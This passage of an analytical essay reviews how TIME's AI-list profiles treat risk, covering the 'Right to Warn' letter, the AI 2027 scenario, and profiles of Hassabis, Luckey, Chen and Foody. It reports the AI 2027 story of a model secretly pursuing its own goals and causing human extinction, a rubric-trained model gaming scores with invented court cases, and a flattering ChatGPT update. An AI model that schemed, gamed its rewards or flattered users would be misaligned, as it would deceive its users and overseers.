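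In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

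- stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and never punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- give current and former employees an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- support a culture of open criticism, in which employees can raise risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

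TIME summarizes these demands fairly but leaves out their limits, such as the protection of trade secrets. Those limits matter because the obvious objection to a right to warn is that employees could use it to leak whatever they liked. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline.

The law has since partly met the letter's demands. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But the law doesn't give employees a general right to go to the press, so it doesn't meet the letter's last two demands. In the EU, whistleblower protections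 have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would protect AI whistleblowers.

On September 6, 2024, the day after publishing the Kokotajlo profile, TIME corrected it because it had attributed OpenAI's definition of AGI to Kokotajlo. The correction was worth making, since readers could have mistaken the company's own description of its goal for a critic's exaggeration. The link in the corrected sentence still leads to one of Kokotajlo's posts. TIME has not corrected the mistakes in Grace's profile, which change the meaning of a survey.

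### AI 2027 and after

Kokotajlo told Pillay that he was worried about catastrophe and about AI concentrating power in the hands of whoever controls it. After leaving OpenAI, he founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, he and his colleagues there published AI 2027, a scenario shaped by both fears.

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By early 2027 its AI writes code better than any human engineer, and thousands of copies speed up the company's research, so each model helps build the next one faster. A later model secretly pursues goals of its own, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the New York Times. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing against China and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its models, leaving a small group of people with enormous power.

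Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge.

The scenario depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about the risks, the timing and whether such an explosion was possible at all. The median respondent to Grace's survey thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

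Kokotajlo later moved his dates back. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes him as writing that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that 2027 had never been a certainty. The revised forecast put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

His group has since changed its method too. Its earlier model relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, acknowledges that nobody knows what task length would mean AI had automated coding, or whether any length would. The August update therefore adds forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their work.

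By then, worries about automated AI research had spread well beyond former lab employees. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee that September, according to the AI Futures Project's blog.

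## Lab leaders, company founders and policymakers

Bengio, Grace and Kokotajlo are known partly for their warnings about AI, so it would be hard to profile them without discussing risk. Most of Pillay's other subjects build or sell AI, and their profiles have much less about what could go wrong. Of the five profiles in the table, only David Holz's includes a critic.

| Profile | Main benefit | Risk mentioned | Who raises it | Reply |
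|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (2024) | Scientific discoveries, better products | Building or using AI the wrong way, changes to human relationships | Hassabis | DeepMind will try to be a good role model |
| Palmer Luckey, Anduril (2024) | Weapons that work despite jamming | None | – | – |
| Andrej Karpathy, Eureka Labs (2024) | Better teaching | None | – | – |
| David Holz, Midjourney (2025, print version) | Distinctive images and videos | Copyright infringement | Disney and Universal | AI training is "fair use" |
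| Brendan Foody, Mercor (2026) | Paid work for experts | None | – | – |

### Demis Hassabis

Pillay (2024) writes in *Demis Hassabis* that Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with a 20-year plan to build AGI, and that he thinks the plan is on track. The profile lists the lab's successes, including systems that beat the best human players at Go and a solution to the protein folding problem, which is to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A month after the profile was published, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein work.

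The profile presents Project Astra, an AI assistant that Google had not yet released, too uncritically. It describes a Google video in which a woman asks Astra where she left her glasses, and reports that Astra answered correctly. In December 2023 Google had promoted its Gemini model with a video edited to make the responses look faster, so a caveat would have helped.

Risk comes up only in Hassabis's own words. At an event held by the payments company Stripe, he predicted that AI would be "the most beneficial technology ever created", provided that people build and use it in the right way. That is a big condition, and the profile doesn't explain what the wrong way would be. Asked by TIME how AI might change human relationships, Hassabis said that "we need to keep an eye on that" and that DeepMind would try to be as good a role model as it could, but its example can't stop a reckless competitor.

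Hassabis had been much blunter elsewhere. In May 2023 he, Bengio, Russell and Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This statement is the profile's most important omission. Without it, Hassabis comes across as an optimist with a few mild worries, although he had publicly classed the technology he was building with pandemics and nuclear war as a danger.

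DeepMind also had a more specific plan than being a role model, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it published in May 2024. The framework describes capability levels at which a model could do severe harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The lab promised to test its models for these capabilities and to add protections when a model approached those levels. The obvious criticism is that DeepMind would be judging its own models.

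Hassabis was also an obvious person to respond to Bengio's complaint that safety work at the leading companies wasn't keeping pace, but his profile doesn't mention the complaint.

The profile also leaves out military use. In an April 2025 TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Billy Perrigo wrote that when Hassabis joined Google, he obtained a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes. Ten years later, the pledge was gone and Google was selling the technology to militaries including those of the United States and Israel.

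Two weeks before Pillay's profile came out, TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote a blog post defending the new policy by arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Perrigo asked Hassabis directly whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI, in a longer interview for TIME's general list of influential people rather than its AI list.

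### Palmer Luckey

Palmer Luckey co-founded the weapons maker Anduril Industries in 2017, after selling his virtual reality company, Oculus, to Facebook for $2 billion. TIME's *Palmer Luckey* (2024) describes drones, rockets and submarines that run on Anduril's Lattice software. It also mentions surveillance towers on the US border with Mexico and drones that were in Ukraine by the second week of the war.

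The profile has no criticism and no discussion of risk, although its main example is a weapon that can find its own targets. Luckey had told NPR that the ALTIUS drone can identify targets and fly into them "even if they're jamming you". Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, so an army would want a drone that can attack without it. But without the link, nobody can call the drone off if it heads for the wrong target, even if the operator approved a target beforehand.

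This objection to autonomous weapons was well known by 2024. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a UN resolution on the urgent need to address concerns about such weapons. Stuart Russell has campaigned against them for years, and in 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that recognize people and kill them. He mainly argues that because no one has to guide each weapon, a small group can launch as many as it can afford.

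The profile leaves out Luckey's position on AI weapons. Fortune's *Palmer Luckey* credits him with using his influence to draw attention to the risks and ethics of AI in warfare. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2025, he argued that there is no moral high ground in a land mine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armor. He is right that a weapon that can tell the difference is better than one that can't, but the alternative to an autonomous drone is often a drone with a human operator, who can also tell the difference.

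The ALTIUS may have performed worse than the profile suggests. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril defended its failures as a normal part of developing weapons.

The profile comes closest to a judgment with the remark that Luckey "has been described as" a hyper-techno-optimist. The description comes from the Financial Times, which the profile links to but doesn't name.

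### Edwin Chen and Brendan Foody

Surge AI and Mercor pay people to write, grade and correct the material that AI companies use to train their models. Pillay profiled Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, in 2025 and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, in 2026.

Chen described the simplest version of this work to Diebold (2022), in *5 Q's for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI*. To train a hate speech detector on 100,000 tweets, a developer first needs people to mark which ones contain hate speech. The detector learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. Also in 2022, Surge checked a sample from a Google dataset of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and judged about 30% of the labels to be mistaken.

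Training today's models takes more elaborate work. Experts write rubrics, or scoring guides, for particular tasks. A rubric for a legal memo might give two points for finding the right statute and three for applying it correctly. The AI company then trains its model to write memos that score well. The Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* covers why labs need rubrics more than raw text, and why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour.

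If the rubric doesn't penalize invented court cases, the model may learn to write memos that score well and mislead the client. This is a small-scale example of Russell's complaint about machines with badly specified goals. The people who write rubrics therefore affect how well an AI system does what its developers intend, even if they don't think of their work as alignment.

Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 without taking outside investment, according to Nguyen (2025) in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*. Its customers include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and by Chen's count it works with more than a million contractors. Some contractors have complained about their treatment. In May 2025 the Los Angeles Times reported accusations that Surge had misclassified its workers as contractors, who have fewer rights than employees. That July, Inc. reported that the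 company had left an internal safety document on what chatbots can and can't say open to the public.

Chen has a different worry about AI. On *Lenny's Podcast* in December 2025, he complained that companies were teaching their models to chase dopamine instead of truth. His targets include public leaderboards, where people glance at two answers and often vote for the flashier one. Surge sells careful grading, so Chen has a commercial interest in saying this, but there is good evidence for the problem. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

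TIME's *Brendan Foody* (2026) clearly describes the work of Mercor's experts, who review a model's output and write ideal answers. Increasingly, they collaborate on fictional projects in simulated environments, producing emails and documents that show how they do their jobs. Mercor says it pays tens of millions of dollars to tens of thousands of experts each week. This is plausible, since its reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026 comes to about $24 million a week.

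"We are creating the largest new job category in history," Foody says, and nobody in the profile disagrees. But tens of thousands of people is a small occupation, and even the million contractors that Surge claims would be far fewer than Uber's drivers and couriers.

The profile presents Mercor only as a creator of jobs and doesn't mention the risk to other people's jobs. In *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, Angelo (2026) reported that Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, expects emotional intelligence and critical thinking to survive automation, and that Mercor's founders want to prove people like him wrong. If they succeed, their company will have helped to automate many of the jobs its experts came from.

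Foody expects knowledge work to shift toward teaching AI, but that helps workers only while models have something to learn from them. An accountant who has taught a model to close a company's books may not need to teach it again, so Mercor has to keep finding new tasks. It has managed to so far, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025. However, The Information, which reported those figures, found that Mercor's growth relies on the biggest AI companies. Mercor's experts work by the hour, while many of the jobs that AI could replace are permanent.

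The only difficulty Foody discusses in the profile is keeping a company's culture while hiring quickly.

### Which risks come up with which subjects

Extreme risk comes up in Pillay's profiles of Bengio, Yao, Grace and Kokotajlo, who are researchers or critics of the industry, but not in the profile of Hassabis, who runs a lab trying to build AGI. Even more oddly, Yao's profile mentions future AI systems that might help create weapons of mass destruction, while Luckey's describes AI weapons that already exist and includes no warning.

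This is partly because a profile covers whatever made its subject influential. Karpathy left OpenAI in February 2024, shortly before Kokotajlo, and said that no particular event had prompted his departure. Pillay's profile, *Andrej Karpathy* (2024), concentrates on his popular lectures about neural networks and his plan for an "AI native" school, where an AI assistant will guide students through a course designed by a person. Questions about OpenAI's safety record would have been out of place in a profile focused on his teaching.

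Lack of space is a weaker excuse. In print, *David Holz* (Pillay, 2025) takes three sentences to cover Midjourney's 20 million users, the copyright lawsuit Disney and Universal filed in June 2025, and the reply from Midjourney's lawyers. Hassabis's profile had room for one sentence about extinction. Perhaps the copyright dispute was easier to report because a lawsuit has a named critic and a reply, which harms that haven't happened yet usually lack.

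The web version of the Holz profile opens with Midjourney TV, a nonstop stream of AI-generated videos. Pillay calls it "surreal, hypnotic, and disorienting" without attributing the words to anyone, so the reaction is, unusually, the writer's own.

Other subjects have dealt with narrower risks in their work. Priya Donti told Climate Change AI that AI can help with climate and energy only if its development respects "planetary limits". Her condition resembles Hassabis's but is easier to check, because people can measure how much electricity a data center uses. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua Named to TIME100 AI List* (2025) credits Amnon Shashua with work on self-driving cars, robotics and language models. He co-wrote a 2017 paper that expressed safe driving as formulas. One gives the gap a car must keep so that it can stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible, but nobody has a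 comparable formula for keeping control of an AGI.

Pillay is not confirmed to have written any of the policymaker profiles on the three lists, including those of Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute, and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047.
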